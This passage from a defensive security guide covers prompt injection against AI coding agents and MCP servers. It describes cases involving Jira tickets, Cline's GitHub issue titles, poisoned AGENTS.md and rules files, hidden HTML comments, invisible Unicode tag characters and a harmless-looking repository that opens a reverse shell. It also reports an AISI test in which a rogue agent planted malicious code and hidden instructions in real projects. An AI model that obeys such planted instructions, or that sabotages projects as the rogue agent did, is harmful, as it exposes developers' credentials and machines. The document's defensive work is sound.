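Supabase responded by making its server wrap database results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. In its documentation, Supabase warns that this is not foolproof, recommends a read-only mode, and advises against connecting the server to production data. Tenet's later experience with warnings suggests that the wrapping is the weakest of these measures. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the reply, though the tokens would still have reached the model. If the server had been kept away from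 production data, the agent would have had no real tokens to find.

#### A Jira ticket

In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated a longer route into Jira, Atlassian's ticket and bug tracker. In its set-up, an email to a support address created a ticket in Zendesk, a customer support system, and an integration copied the ticket into Jira. Jira's least trusted writer was therefore anyone who could send an email, even if only staff had Jira accounts.

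A developer then asked Cursor to work on the ticket, which it read through a Jira MCP server. The agent found secrets in the developer's code repository and sent them to a web address that Zenity's researchers controlled. When the researchers asked for access keys by name, the model resisted, so they gave the keys a harmless name and described what the keys looked like. A filter that searched tickets for words such as "password" or "key" could easily miss the reworded ticket.

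Cursor, which makes the host, called this a known issue. It advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. That advice is hard to apply to Jira because one server can return a manager's ticket and a stranger's email in the same reply.

### Attacks outside demonstrations

In the cases so far, researchers wrote the planted text to demonstrate a weakness. The clearest example of real damage involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers had set up a workflow in which Claude automatically sorted new GitHub issues. The workflow inserted each issue's title into Claude's prompt, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue.

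On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published an account of how an issue title could make Claude run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's release workflow would later reuse, and so get the credentials for publishing new versions. Cline removed the issue-sorting workflow, but on 17 February somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package. This version had an added step that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available.

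Cline confirmed the unauthorised release. Khan linked it to an issue title, saying that someone had found his proof of concept and used it against Cline to get the credentials. The workflow copied the title straight into the prompt, without an MCP server. The title field still belongs on the writer list, because a registered outsider could fill it and an agent with access to valuable credentials read it.

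The rogue agent in the AISI test also tried this on a real developer. It was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and AISI had given it internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards for an exercise. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it wrongly concluded that infecting two open-source projects would help it complete its task. It sent a pull request with malicious code to one project, myNetwork, and opened an issue on the other, myPhotos, with a hidden instruction for the developer's Claude Code.

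Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, discovered both and warned the maintainer. AISI's preliminary investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. The attempt targeted a real person's agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would have followed the instructions.

*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that Datadog also caught an attacker's AI agent making malicious contributions to its open-source repositories. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week, too many for people to read every description before an agent does.

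Confirmed cases are still far fewer than demonstrations, perhaps partly because a successful attack is hard to notice. In the Sentry case, a developer would have seen an agent investigate an error and run a diagnostic tool, as they had asked.

### The web team's list

For the web team, suppose that the error tracker accepts reports with a public key, that any GitHub user can open or comment on an issue, and that only staff can merge changes into the repository. The list then looks like this:

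| Record | Field | Least trusted writer | Outsider-writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error report | Title, error message, stack trace and tags | Anyone | Yes |
| Error report | Visitor's comment | Anyone | Yes |
| Error report | Suggested fix from the tracker's AI | Anyone, through the text the AI read | Yes |
| Error report | Report number and time of arrival | Operator | No |
| Issue | Title, description, comments and author's name | Registered outsiders | Yes |
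| Issue | Labels and assigned developer | Staff | No |
| Repository file | Contents of a merged file | Staff | No |
| All servers | Tool descriptions and server instructions | Operator | No |

Outsiders can write to at least one field in each of the 25 error reports and 10 issues. A stranger could therefore plant an instruction in 35 of the 40 records the agent reads each day (87.5%), or 8,750 of the 10,000 it reads in a year. There may well be no planted instructions in any of them.

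The other 5 records are repository files, and their class depends on the assumption about merging. A file in an open pull request belongs to whoever proposed it.

The team could cut the number of records that outsiders can write to from 35 to 25 by changing its settings so that only staff can open and comment on issues, but customers would lose a way to report bugs. Removing the visitor's comment from error reports would not lower the count, because a stranger with the public key can also write the error message.

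Suppose the team instead limits the agent to errors from its own web servers, which send their reports with a secret key. A stranger can no longer forge a whole report, but may still be able to write part of one. If a visitor types a sentence into a date field, the server may quote it in full in an error message saying that the date is invalid. To prevent this, the team would have to change its software to leave out what visitors typed.

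## Deciding which files may give the agent instructions

According to the web team's writer list, the 5 repository files are the only records of the day that outsiders can't write to. Even so, the agent shouldn't treat everything in them as an instruction. It should follow a line in AGENTS.md that names the tests to run before opening a pull request, but treat a comment in `profile.js` that explains what a function does as information.

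AGENTS.md is an instruction file, which agents follow by design. Many coding agents look for it, and Claude Code has its own, CLAUDE.md. Developers write a README mainly for people, but it usually contains installation steps that an agent also needs. For each of these files, the team has to decide whether the agent may take instructions from it, on what subjects, and who approves changes to it.

### Why "never obey a file" fails

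An agent should be able to take instructions from some files, although accepting them only from the developer would be simpler. A developer who asks the agent to get a project running is asking it to follow the README. AGENTS.md saves the developer from repeating the project's build commands and conventions in every conversation.

Obeying every file with a recognised name is unsafe, since anyone can call a file AGENTS.md. Prompt Security reports that VS Code automatically includes AGENTS.md in the agent's context, so any repository a developer opens can change the agent's goals. In the company's demonstration, a harmless-looking text file led an agent to email internal data outside the organisation.

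Google Cloud warns that reusing instruction files across repositories creates a supply-chain risk. Such a file can affect which tools the agent uses, which files it trusts and what it ignores without containing exploit code. A scanner that looks for malicious code could therefore miss a harmful instruction file.

### How often agents obeyed a poisoned rules file

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports tests with AIShellJack, a program that measures how coding assistants react to a poisoned rules file. A rules file contains instructions for a particular product, such as Cursor's `.cursorrules`. The researchers wrote 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

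*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports tests of assistants including Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 on five real projects in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript. In each test, a test program loaded a poisoned rules file, gave the assistant an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands the assistant ran. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

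For Cursor, the rate also depended on what the planted text asked for:

| Category | What the attacker is after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A first foothold on the machine | 93.3% |
| Discovery | An overview of the project and its files | 91.1% |
| Collection | Gathering data | 77.0% |
| Privilege escalation | Wider permissions | 71% |
| Credential access | Passwords and keys | 68.2% |
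| Exfiltration | Sending data out | 55.6% |

Initial access and discovery both exceed 84%, so the 41% to 84% range can't span these categories. It is more likely a range across products or projects.

Copilot's rates were generally "20-30% lower" than Cursor's. Where the attack worked on Cursor in 84% of runs, it would have worked on Copilot in more than half, either 54% to 64% if the difference is in percentage points or 59% to 67% if it is a share of Cursor's rate.

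A team shouldn't apply these rates to error reports or issues. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) explains that the agent treats a rules file in a cloned repository (one copied to the developer's machine) as trusted configuration. The planted text therefore had an authority that a visitor's comment doesn't have. The tested versions date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The program also counted only commands that ran, so the rates would probably be lower where a developer reads and approves each command before it runs.

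Better models can solve only part of this problem, because an assistant that follows a rules file is working as its makers intended. The team has more control over what goes into the file than over how the model responds to it.

### The right name and place, but the wrong author

An instruction file can change after the developer has checked it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on OpenAI's Codex through a dependency (outside code that a project uses). A compromised Go library checked for an environment variable that indicated it was running under Codex. If it found the variable, it wrote a malicious AGENTS.md with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program's main functions and leave the change out of its pull request summaries.

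A compromised library can do a lot of harm by itself. The planted AGENTS.md let the attacker go further by getting Codex to add the harmful code to the project and hide it from reviewers. The file was where Codex looks for instructions, but nobody on the project had written or approved it.

Reviewing AGENTS.md in pull requests wouldn't have caught this, because the library wrote the file in the environment where the agent was working. Someone would have had to compare the file with the approved version after the library ran.

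An instruction file can also turn up outside any project. Suppose a developer unpacks an archive from a website that leaves an AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. If the developer later starts an agent there to sort invoices, a host that identifies instruction files by name may load it as instructions. A rule about who may merge changes doesn't help, because the file never passed through a repository. The team also needs a rule about which folders can contain instruction files.

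### A repository with no malicious code in it

A careful reading of the files might not reveal some attacks. Mozilla's security research team 0DIN demonstrated one such attack on 25 June 2026, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). Tom's Hardware explains that a developer only had to ask Claude Code to set up a project from the attacker's GitHub repository. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository contained no malicious instructions or code, only set-up notes that Claude Code followed.

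In the attack described in OffSeq's *0DIN*, a set-up step failed with an error, and the agent ran the initialisation command suggested as the remedy. That command fetched and executed text from a DNS record (an entry in the internet's address directory) that the attacker controlled. This opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker could run commands with the developer's permissions. According to Tom's Hardware, the attacker could then reach passwords, access keys, documents and browser sessions, among other things.

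A suspicious reviewer might still have asked why project setup required running text from a DNS record. But the attacker could change the record at any time, so checking it would only have shown what it contained at the time.

Tom's Hardware says almost every agent is susceptible. This extrapolates from a demonstration that used Claude Code, but it is reasonable for any agent that follows set-up notes and runs commands unsupervised.

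A README can be accurate and still lead to harm. If the team lets the agent follow a README's installation instructions, the team is also trusting the commands in it and whatever they download.

### Skills that arrive as resources

Instruction files can come from an MCP server as well as from disk, because the Skills over MCP extension lets a server deliver a skill's files as resources. The main instructions are in SKILL.md, at the root of the skill's folder. For example, the web team's code-hosting server could supply a skill on reviewing pull requests with the server's tools.

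The working group first considered a new kind of server offering for skills, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP. The group chose resources instead, so a host fetches a skill with the same `resources/read` request it uses for an error report. Skill addresses conventionally begin with `skill://`, which makes them easier to find in logs. But the server chooses the address, so the prefix is not evidence of who wrote the text.

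#### Status

SEP-2640, the proposal for the extension, changed a lot during 2026. In March, *Add draft SEP for Skills Extension* (pja-ant, 2026) proposed listing skills in a resource at the fixed address `skill://index.json`, without digests or new request types. By late August, the draft used a new request, `skills/list`, and gave a digest for each file. According to the Model Context Protocol, the proposal was merged on 13 September 2026 and is now Final.

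Older guides and software are still around. For example, mcpkit's *skills* (2026), a library released on 22 August, still uses `skill://index.json`. A developer who finds that address in a guide should treat the guide as out of date.

"Final" is the status of the proposal. The extension has a separate stage, which can be Experimental, Beta or Stable according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, and Beta still allows changes that break existing software. Extensions are off by default at every stage, so neither hosts nor servers have to support skills.

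#### How a skill reaches the model

Arcade, which runs MCP gateways for companies, described the draft shortly before the merge. The details should be checked against the published specification, but the sequence was:

1. The server declares `io.modelcontextprotocol/skills` among its capabilities. In the July 2026 version of MCP it does this in its reply to `server/discover`, and in older versions during the opening handshake.
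2. The host sends `skills/list`. For each skill it receives an address, a revision, a list of files and the front matter, which is the block at the top of SKILL.md with the skill's name and description. A second request, `skills/get`, returns the entry for one skill.
3. The host can show the model only the names and descriptions at first, so that a server with thousands of skills doesn't fill the context.
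4. When the model needs a skill, the host fetches SKILL.md and any supporting files with `resources/read`, one request per file. It can then check each file against its digest.

With the revision omitted and the digests shortened, an entry for the web team might look like this:

```json
{
  "uri": "skill://code-host/review-pr/SKILL.md",
  "frontmatter": {
    "name": "review-pr",
    "description": "Review a pull request with this server's tools"
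  },
  "resources": [
    {
      "uri": "skill://code-host/review-pr/SKILL.md",
      "digest": "sha256:9c1e...",
      "size": 2140
    },
    {
      "uri": "skill://code-host/review-pr/references/checklist.md",
      "digest": "sha256:47ab...",
      "size": 3890
    }
  ]
}
```

The last folder in the address must match the skill's name, here `review-pr`. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* requires the file list to include SKILL.md as well as every supporting file. But Khadder's sample reply in *What are Skills over MCP?* has digests only for the supporting files, so a host that relied on such a list couldn't verify the main instructions in SKILL.md.

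#### Untrusted instructions

pja-ant's draft requires hosts to treat skill content as untrusted input to the model, and Arcade reports the same rule in the later draft. The agent can still follow a skill's advice on how to do a task, but the skill doesn't give it permission to do anything. If the `review-pr` skill includes a step that opens a private repository, the host should apply the same checks as it would without the skill.

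A skill's front matter may contain shell commands or hooks, which are commands that run when a particular event occurs. The drafts also forbid a host from running these for a skill from a server unless the user has explicitly agreed to it for that skill. Otherwise, pja-ant warns, the server could run its own code on the user's machine.

The ban restricts what the host does automatically. The model can still read "run this script first" in SKILL.md and call its own terminal function. If the developer lets the agent run terminal commands without approval, the script will run despite the ban.

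Some toolkits add further precautions. mcpkit never runs skill files or writes them to disk, and it has a test that fails if a later change makes either possible. The mcp-use documentation recommends that hosts ask the user before activating a skill or the tools it allows.

Users also need to see where a skill comes from. pja-ant's draft recommended finding, loading and treating skills from a server the same way as skills on disk, which is convenient but can hide the source. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* warns that a malicious skill can use a legitimate skill's name, because no owner's name is attached. If the web team had its own `review-pr`, a developer could easily approve the server's version by mistake. Arcade says hosts should show which server a skill came from, for instance by labeling it "code-host: review-pr".

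A skill is also an unreliable place for safety rules. Arcade reports that agents in early working group experiments often failed to activate the skills available to them.

### What a digest proves

A SHA-256 digest is a hash of a file, written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. If the digest of the file the host received matches the listed digest, the host has the file that the server listed.

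But the file and the list come from the same server, so a dishonest operator can write a harmful skill and list its digest correctly. pja-ant left digests out of the March draft, arguing that an authenticated connection already protects files in transit. That is largely true, but a host can also store a digest when the user approves a skill and use it later to detect changes.

Suppose a web team developer reads `review-pr` on Monday and approves it. On Wednesday the server's operator adds an instruction to include the repository's settings file in every review. The server recalculates the digest in its list, so a host that only compares the file with the list accepts the new version. If the host kept Monday's digest, it can detect the change and ask the developer to approve the file again.

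The host has to keep the digests of all the skill's files. If it kept only the digest of SKILL.md, the operator could put the new line in `checklist.md`, which the agent reads because of an instruction in SKILL.md. The host also needs a rule for files without a listed digest. When a host uses mcpkit to verify such a file, mcpkit returns an error instead of the unverified text.

Servers can mark files as dynamic instead of providing digests, for example when they generate a skill for each user. Nobody can approve that text in advance, so the team should either refuse dynamic skills or let the agent use them only as information. A digest also doesn't cover what a file's commands download. Every file in the 0DIN repository could have matched its digest, because the harmful text came from a DNS record.

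OpenAI, by contrast, copies a server's skills into a plugin when the developer submits it, and ChatGPT and Codex use that copy, according to *Build skills*. To change a skill, the developer has to scan the server again and submit a new version of the plugin. Arcade objects that users don't get immediate updates, which it considers the extension's main attraction. For a team that wants its agent to follow only approved text, the copy is safer because the server's operator can't change it immediately, but corrections also take longer to arrive.

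Some skills are too long for anyone to approve properly. The draft allowed up to 512 files and 16 MB per skill. That much plain English would be about 2.7 million words, or nearly 180 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. According to Arcade, OpenAI's limit is 5 MB per skill, which would still take more than 50 hours to read. The team should limit skills to a length that someone will read in full.

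OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top10 v0.5* recommends rejecting skills that lack a cryptographic signature. Unlike a digest, a signature ties the file to whoever holds the signing key. The keyholder can still sign a skill or server that contains bad advice. Anthropic's documentation, which ramimac.me quotes, recommends using skills only from trusted sources because a malicious skill can direct Claude to use tools in ways that don't match its stated purpose.

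### Five questions for each file

The team can decide about any file, whether on disk or from a server, by answering these questions in order:

1. Location: Is the file in a place where the team has agreed to keep instructions? For repository files this means a listed path in the main branch of the team's own repository. For skills it means a named skill on a named server. An AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder fails here, and so does one in somebody else's cloned repository.
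2. Author: Who wrote this version? The writer list gives the least trusted person who could have. If that is an outsider, or nobody knows, a staff member has to adopt the text before the agent may follow it.
3. Review: Has someone other than the author read the whole text, including characters that an editor may not display, and checked what its commands download? On GitHub, the team can require approval from particular people for changes to particular files by listing them in a CODEOWNERS file and turning on the matching branch rule.
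4. Scope: What may the file decide? AGENTS.md might choose tests, build commands and code style. It has no good reason to ask for passwords, send data to a web address or keep changes out of a pull request summary.
5. Re-approval: Is this still the version that the reviewer approved? The team stores a hash at approval and compares it when the agent starts, and again after installing dependencies. If the hash differs, the file goes back to the second question. Server configuration that changes after approval needs a similar check.

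A file that fails a question isn't off limits. The agent can still read it for information, just as it reads error reports.

The scope is mainly a standard for reviewers. If the web team's AGENTS.md included an instruction to upload logs to an outside address, a reviewer could reject it without proving bad intent. But once a file is in the model's context, the model may follow an instruction outside the scope, and only limits on the agent's permissions can reliably prevent that.

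The procedure works best for files that change rarely. A team that edits AGENTS.md every day will soon approve changes without reading them, so it helps to keep the file short and put frequently changing information elsewhere.

It would also have only partly protected against 0DIN's repository. The README would have failed the first question because the repository belonged to a stranger, but a developer who wanted to try the project would probably have asked the agent to follow the README anyway. In that case, it is safer to set up the project on a temporary machine with no passwords or keys.

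### The web team's five files

Suppose the five files the agent reads today are `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `README.md`, `package.json` and `profile.js`. The agent reads the last four from the main branch. It reads `AGENTS.md` from an outsider's pull request, which corrects a date format and also edits that file. Outsiders can therefore write to 36 of the day's 40 records (90%), up from 35.

| File | Least trusted writer of this version | What it may instruct the agent about |
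|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, as changed in the pull request | Registered outsiders | Nothing |
| CLAUDE.md | Staff | Tests, build commands and code style |
| README.md | Staff | Installation, when a developer asks for it |
| `package.json` | Staff | Nothing, but it defines commands that other files name |
| `profile.js` | Staff | Nothing |

The changed AGENTS.md fails the first question because it isn't in the main branch. The agent should follow the approved version there and treat the outsider's version as text to review, even if the edit looks like an improvement.

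This can go wrong when the agent tests the date format. To run the outsider's code, someone checks out the pull request's branch, which puts the outsider's AGENTS.md in the working folder. A host that loads instruction files by name would then load that version. The team can avoid this by reviewing the changes without checking out the branch, or by restoring the approved file with `git checkout main -- AGENTS.md` before starting the agent.

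Restoring one file may not be enough, because some agents also read instruction files in subfolders and the outsider may have added one. `git diff --name-only main...date-fix` lists every file that changed on a branch called `date-fix`. The team should check this list for every instruction file name its agent recognises and delete any new instruction files from the working folder.

The edit to AGENTS.md may still be useful, for example if the old version names a test command that no longer works. But the team's procedure treats a staff merge as approval, so someone who merges the pull request to get the date format change would also approve the new instructions. It is better to ask the outsider to submit the two changes separately. A staff member can then review the AGENTS.md edit by itself, merge it, and store the new hash.

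`package.json` defines what `npm test` does, even though it contains no advice for the agent. Suppose the outsider had changed that definition and left AGENTS.md alone. AGENTS.md would pass all five questions, the agent would follow its approved instruction to run `npm test`, and the outsider's command would run on the developer's machine. The approval therefore covers only the command as defined in the main branch. For an outsider's branch, the team should run the tests in an isolated environment with no access to the team's passwords or private repositories.

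## Finding hidden text and screening what the agent reads

A staff member who reviews the outsider's edit to AGENTS.md could approve text they never saw. The reviewer usually looks at a rendered page, but the model gets the raw text, where a writer can include words that the rendered page doesn't show.

### Where the two views differ

| Hiding place | What the person doesn't see | What the model receives |
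|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | The whole comment, once the page is rendered | The comment, if the host passes on the raw text |
| Invisible Unicode characters | All of them, in most viewers | The characters, which some models can decode |
| Text in the background colour | The text, unless they select it | The text like any other |
| Text beyond a preview's cut-off | Everything after the cut | The whole field, up to the host's own limit |
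| Metadata fields | Fields the page doesn't display, such as an image's alternative text | Every field the server returns |
| Text in an image | Small or faint lettering | The image, if the host passes it on and the model accepts images |

GitHub issues use Markdown, a plain-text format that also allows HTML. Anything between `<!--` and `-->` is an HTML comment and does not appear on the finished page. Text can also be hidden in the opening line of a code block, which normally names the programming language. In an example from GitHub, that line instead contains a request for a list of the user's private repositories, and the page displays only the harmless code below it.

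Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters with no visible shape. Among them are the tag characters, which mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation and so can spell out a whole invisible sentence. They began as language markers and later became part of some emoji, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*.

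Whether a character is invisible depends on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though some may still show up in certain browsers or editors.

The visitor's comment in error report 4812, "the page froze when I pressed Save.", has 35 visible characters. If the tracker had stored 155, the other 120 would be hidden. If those were tag characters, they could hold about 20 English words. Another scheme uses two zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code and needs eight per letter, so 120 would hold only 15 letters.

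Text in an image gets past any filter that reads only text. This affects the web team if visitors can attach screenshots and the host passes them to the model.

### What hiding adds to an attack

Orca Security demonstrated an attack that used a hidden comment in a GitHub issue to target Copilot in GitHub Codespaces, a cloud service for writing code. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt.

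The researchers first added a visible line to an issue requesting a dark mode, telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, and it did. They then put their real instructions in an HTML comment, so a developer looking at the issue would see only an ordinary feature request.

The hidden text made Copilot check out a pull request the researchers had prepared. The pull request contained a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, which Copilot followed to read an access token stored outside the project's folder. Copilot then created a JSON file with the token in the web address of the file's schema. The editor fetches such addresses automatically, so it sent the token to the researchers' server. The token gave them read and write access to the repository. The Hacker News (2026) calls the attack RoguePilot, and SecurityWeek reports that GitHub has patched the weakness.

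Hiding the text made the attack harder for a person to notice, but it wasn't necessary, since Copilot had already obeyed a visible instruction. The issue that Invariant Labs used against GitHub's MCP server in 2025 had no hidden text. It contained praise for the project, a complaint that its author wasn't better known, and a request for the agent to fix this by reading the author's other repositories and writing about them. Tenet's fake error report was also in plain view and looked like routine advice from Sentry.

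Hiding text helps an attacker most when someone reads the material before the agent acts on it, such as when staff merge an instruction file, approve a skill or attach a report by hand. Nobody on the web team reads the day's 25 error reports before the agent does, so an attacker has little reason to conceal instructions planted in them.

Hidden text is also easier for a program to find than persuasive visible text, because a visitor reporting a frozen page has no reason to type 120 tag characters in a row.

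### Whether models follow invisible characters

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested whether planted text would reach the model, using a deliberately malicious MCP server and eight ways of planting text in tool descriptions and related fields. All eight delivered the text to the point where a host would pass it to the model. Only the version in tag characters was invisible in the view where a user approves the server. Three independently written server libraries gave the same results.

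Rashidi's test didn't involve a model, so it doesn't show whether one would follow hidden instructions. It also covered tool metadata rather than records, but a record's `text` field is the same kind of JSON string and should preserve the characters just as well.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested five models and graded 8,308 answers. Each model got a trivia question with an invisible instruction to reply with a different word. Some runs also gave the model a tool for running Python code, which it could use to decode the characters. The table gives the share of answers that followed the hidden instruction:

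| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

(Graves also gives a ranking with lower figures, such as 47.4% for Sonnet, and labels it as runs with the tool. Those figures are close to the averages of runs with and without it.)

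These rates overstate the danger to the web team because they average four conditions, and in three of them the system prompt told the model about the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. A visitor who can only fill in a comment field can't change the system prompt. When the model got no such hint, it followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of runs without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. A coding agent can usually run code, so the range with the tool fits it better.

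That range may not apply to harmful instructions or newer models. The test's instruction to reply with the wrong word was harmless, and a model might be more suspicious of an instruction to send out a password. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2 and the newest Anthropic model was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a team using a later model would need to run its own test.

Invisible text is more likely to work in a skill because agents normally take instructions from skills. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a security blog post from February 2026, describes using tag characters to hide instructions in a copy of a real skill from OpenAI's collection. Claude Code followed them and ran a command that downloaded and executed a script. The author had turned on automatic approval for terminal commands.

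When the author tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. The author didn't know whether Anthropic had made this change deliberately, and found that the claude.ai website didn't have the same protection. The result can differ between two products from the same company, and can change within days.

HTML comments are a more dependable hiding place, because they contain ordinary letters that the model doesn't have to decode. *When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one was added to a skill for formatting code. The comment contained instructions to list environment variables, read files with passwords and send data to an outside address. The user asked only for their code to be formatted, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air both responded with at least one of the harmful tool calls.

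Both models stopped and reported the hidden text when the system prompt described skills as untrusted and prohibited reading or sending sensitive data. This looks better than Tenet's results, in which agents ran the attacker's code despite being told to ignore untrusted data. But Wang and colleagues report only a yes or no for each model and condition, which is too little to show that such a prompt is reliable.

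### Cleaning a record

Cleaning removes hidden text from a record, or makes it visible, before the record reaches the model. It has to cover titles and bodies, in tool results as well as `resources/read` responses.

1. Save the original, with its hash and the time, somewhere the agent can't read. If the cleaned copy replaced it, nobody could later find out what the hidden text said.
2. Compare the raw text with the rendered text. Display the record as a person would see it, extract the words and look for anything that appears only in the raw version. This finds HTML comments and code block labels. Text in the background colour may need a check of the styling, since extracting the words from a page can include it.
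3. Search the raw text for invisible characters and record what you find. Do this before normalising, which can change the evidence.
4. Normalise, so that different ways of writing the same character become one. This doesn't remove hidden text by itself. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that even NFKC, the more aggressive of the two common methods, leaves tag characters in place.
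5. Strip the hidden parts or replace them with visible labels.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing changes, because removing one character can bring two halves of another together.
7. Give the reviewer and the model the same cleaned text. If only one of them gets it, the two views differ again.

A change to gh-aw, GitHub's software for agent workflows, handles text at the character level in four steps. It first normalises the text with NFC, the milder method, then removes zero-width characters, then controls that reverse the direction of text, and finally turns full-width letters into ordinary ones.

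This Python function does the labelling in step 5:

```python
import unicodedata

def show_hidden(text):
    out = []
    for ch in text:
        n = ord(ch)
        selector = 0xFE00 <= n <= 0xFE0F or 0xE0100 <= n <= 0xE01EF
        control = unicodedata.category(ch) in ("Cf", "Cc")
        if selector or (control and ch not in "\r\n\t"):
            out.append(f"[U+{n:04X}]")
        else:
            out.append(ch)
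    return "".join(out)
```

It replaces each control or format character with its Unicode number, so a zero-width space becomes `[U+200B]`. It does the same for variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of a character but can also encode text. It misses HTML comments and a few blank characters that Unicode classes as letters.

A single hit is rarely an attack. The Embrace The Red scanner gives a high rating to more than 10 tag characters in a row, or more than 100 scattered through a file. When the author ran it on OpenAI's skills and a public collection of skills for the OpenClaw agent, the hits were ordinary emoji and a few test cases for security scanners.

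### What cleaning breaks

Graves advises against removing every zero-width character, because some have legitimate uses, and recommends targeting the patterns that encode text. The zero-width joiner holds many emoji together, and without it a family emoji displays as separate people. Some Indian scripts also need it to form the right letter shapes, and Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words.

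According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, tag characters also have legitimate uses as modifiers in special character sequences. The Scottish flag emoji is a black flag followed by six tag characters, and stripping them leaves only the black flag. A filter with a threshold of 10 consecutive tag characters lets the emoji through.

NFKC can change the meaning of technical text. For example, it turns `x²` into `x2`, while NFC keeps the superscript, so NFKC is a poor choice for bug reports about formulas.

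HTML filters can damage code. A contributor to GitHub's MCP server, blackwell-systems, reported in *fix(sanitize): preserve angle brackets inside code blocks and inline code* that the server's filter mistook part of a programming type for an HTML tag and removed it. An issue containing `mut_raw_ptr<int>` reached the agent as `mut_raw_ptr`. If the bug was a wrong type between the brackets, the agent would have lost the detail it needed.

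For the same reason, the team shouldn't clean source files before passing them to an agent that will edit them. The agent might write the cleaned version back and delete comments or characters the program needs. It is safer to scan each pull request for hidden characters and have a person look at any that turn up. Since May 2025, GitHub's website has shown a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub recommends opening these files in an editor such as VS Code, which highlights the characters by default.

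### What GitHub's MCP server removes

In December 2025, GitHub announced that its MCP server now cleans the text of issues and pull requests by default. Glama hosts a copy of the filter's source code, though GitHub may have changed the filter since.

| | Removed | Left in |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Tag characters, zero-width spaces and non-joiners, direction controls, soft hyphens, invisible mathematical operators | Zero-width joiners and variation selectors |
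| HTML | Comments, and any element or attribute outside a permitted list | Links, and the address, title and alternative text of images |
| Code blocks | Labels that contain a space, have more than 48 characters or use unusual symbols | Short language names, and the code itself |

Filtering by this list leaves family emoji intact but breaks Persian text and the Scottish flag. The list also misses some hiding places. The most useful one for an attacker is probably an image's alternative text, which can hold a whole sentence in ordinary letters and which web pages normally display only when the image fails to load. Variation selectors can also hide text, but the model would have to decode it.

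GitHub's announcement mentions issues and pull requests but not the contents of repository files. The web team can check this on its own version by repeating the tracing test with markers in an HTML comment, an image's alternative text, a code block label and a file.

The filter doesn't remove visible instructions. According to the GitHub issue that proposed it, filtering "doesn't prevent such attacks", but a user who inspects responses before approving an action can at least see the attempt. When an agent runs unattended, no user inspects the responses.

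### Detectors that look for instructions

A team can screen for visible instructions with a detector, a program that estimates whether a text is an attack. The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases. Others compare the text's meaning with that of known attacks or use a second model to judge the text.

Phrase lists are easy to get around, as Sentry's block on one string from Tenet's tests showed. In Rashidi's experiment, four of the eight techniques got past a string-matching filter, and three of those four were fully visible to the user. The filter raised no false alarms on 25 harmless tool descriptions, but that is a small sample. A filter that wrongly flags 11% of harmless descriptions would still flag none of the 25 about once in 20 tries.

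Issues are especially hard to screen because honest and planted requests can be worded alike. A detector therefore has to look for narrower signs, such as a mention of passwords or an order to disregard earlier rules, but honest bug reports about a login page can contain those too.

#### The audit of a layered defence

CASCADE is a defence for MCP that combines several detectors and runs entirely on local hardware. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), re-examined their published results record by record in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They used a test set of 5,000 texts, with 3,479 labelled malicious and 1,521 labelled benign.

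The main pipeline first applies a set of rules, then compares the text's meaning with that of 565 reference texts and combines the results into a score. According to the documentation, it allows text that scores below 0.36, sends text that scores from 0.36 up to 0.49 to a person for review, and blocks anything higher. A local Llama 3 model can then check some of the review cases and block them.

| Set-up | Malicious texts flagged | Benign texts flagged | Malicious texts blocked | Benign texts blocked | All texts sent to a person |
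|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule engine | 61.05% | 6.05% | 61.05% | 6.05% | 0% |
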